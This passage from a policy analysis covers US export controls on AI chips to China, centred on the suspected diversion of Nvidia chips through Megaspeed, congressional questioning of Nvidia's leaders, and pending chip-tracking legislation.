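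By June 2026 Chinese authorities were not letting domestic AI companies buy the chips Washington had approved, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). But an American official said that H200 shipments had begun, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, so Beijing's block was probably partial or temporary. Congress does not control Chinese demand, and a ban on legal sales hurts China less if Beijing is already turning the chips away.

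### Megaspeed and the Nvidia inquiry

The case for the bills grew in November 2026, when a suspected case of chip diversion reached Nvidia's leadership. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, of routing Nvidia chips to China. BIS began examining the company in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a compilation of public allegations and official replies.

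Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that the company still imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after that. The imports do not show who sold the chips or whether any went on to China, but they suggest that cutting off a customer has limited effect if the customer can buy through someone else. A location check would still work after such a resale.

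Lawmakers also want to know how the administration handled the case. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025 and said he had permission from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS. Commerce's inquiry then stalled, and the case later moved to the Justice Department. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". Public Trust Tracker also records that the Justice Department had asked for the case, which would be an ordinary reason for Commerce to stop, even though the sequence looks bad.

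Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) says American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation led by the Justice Department. Public Trust Tracker says the Justice Department itself has not confirmed it. Both can be right if another agency confirmed it. No charges were public at the start of December.

Security officials also suspected that a businesswoman with links to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was spying for China. This remains an allegation, and Huang has denied sharing secrets. He left his post on 12 November and returned 11 days later. The day he left, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was growing consensus in Congress for limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

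House members interviewed Huang behind closed doors on 1 December. Gioino (2026) reported in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* that after about 11 hours Huang had acknowledged that some Nvidia chips ended up in China, but said the company had not known. A Republican senator responded by demanding the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company. The letters are the right evidence to ask for, because Huang's defence depends on what Nvidia knew and when.

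Teter answered questions under oath for nine and a half hours the next day. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had named Teter as the person in charge of export compliance and that Teter had said it wasn't really him. Mast said Nvidia probably had "controls like a video game chip-making company", according to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). These are lawmakers' summaries of private interviews and may leave out qualifications, but Mast, a Republican, and Meeks had the same complaint after hearing the same testimony. In November, before the interviews, Nvidia had announced a board committee to oversee export compliance, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026).

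SCMP's early-December story on the interview, which appeared in Malaysia as *Nvidia's top lawyer questioned by US Congress as Jensen Huang returns* (The Star, 2026), has no confirmed author.

The Megaspeed case supports tracking but also shows the limits of the Chip Security Act. Location checks could have revealed any chips the company shipped to China. They would not have flagged any it kept in Southeast Asia and rented to Chinese customers, where only controls on remote access would have applied.

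At the end of November, The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026) still described tracking rules and a Blackwell ban as possible results of the inquiry. Some lawmakers tried a faster route, adding chip limits to the annual defence bill. That tactic failed in 2025 for the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Negotiators dropped it from the final bill.

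The separate bills are also short of time, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Democrats will then control the House, with Meeks in line to chair the Foreign Affairs Committee. He has criticised both the H200 sales and Nvidia's compliance, so the committee would probably be receptive to new versions of the bills, but their sponsors would have to start again.
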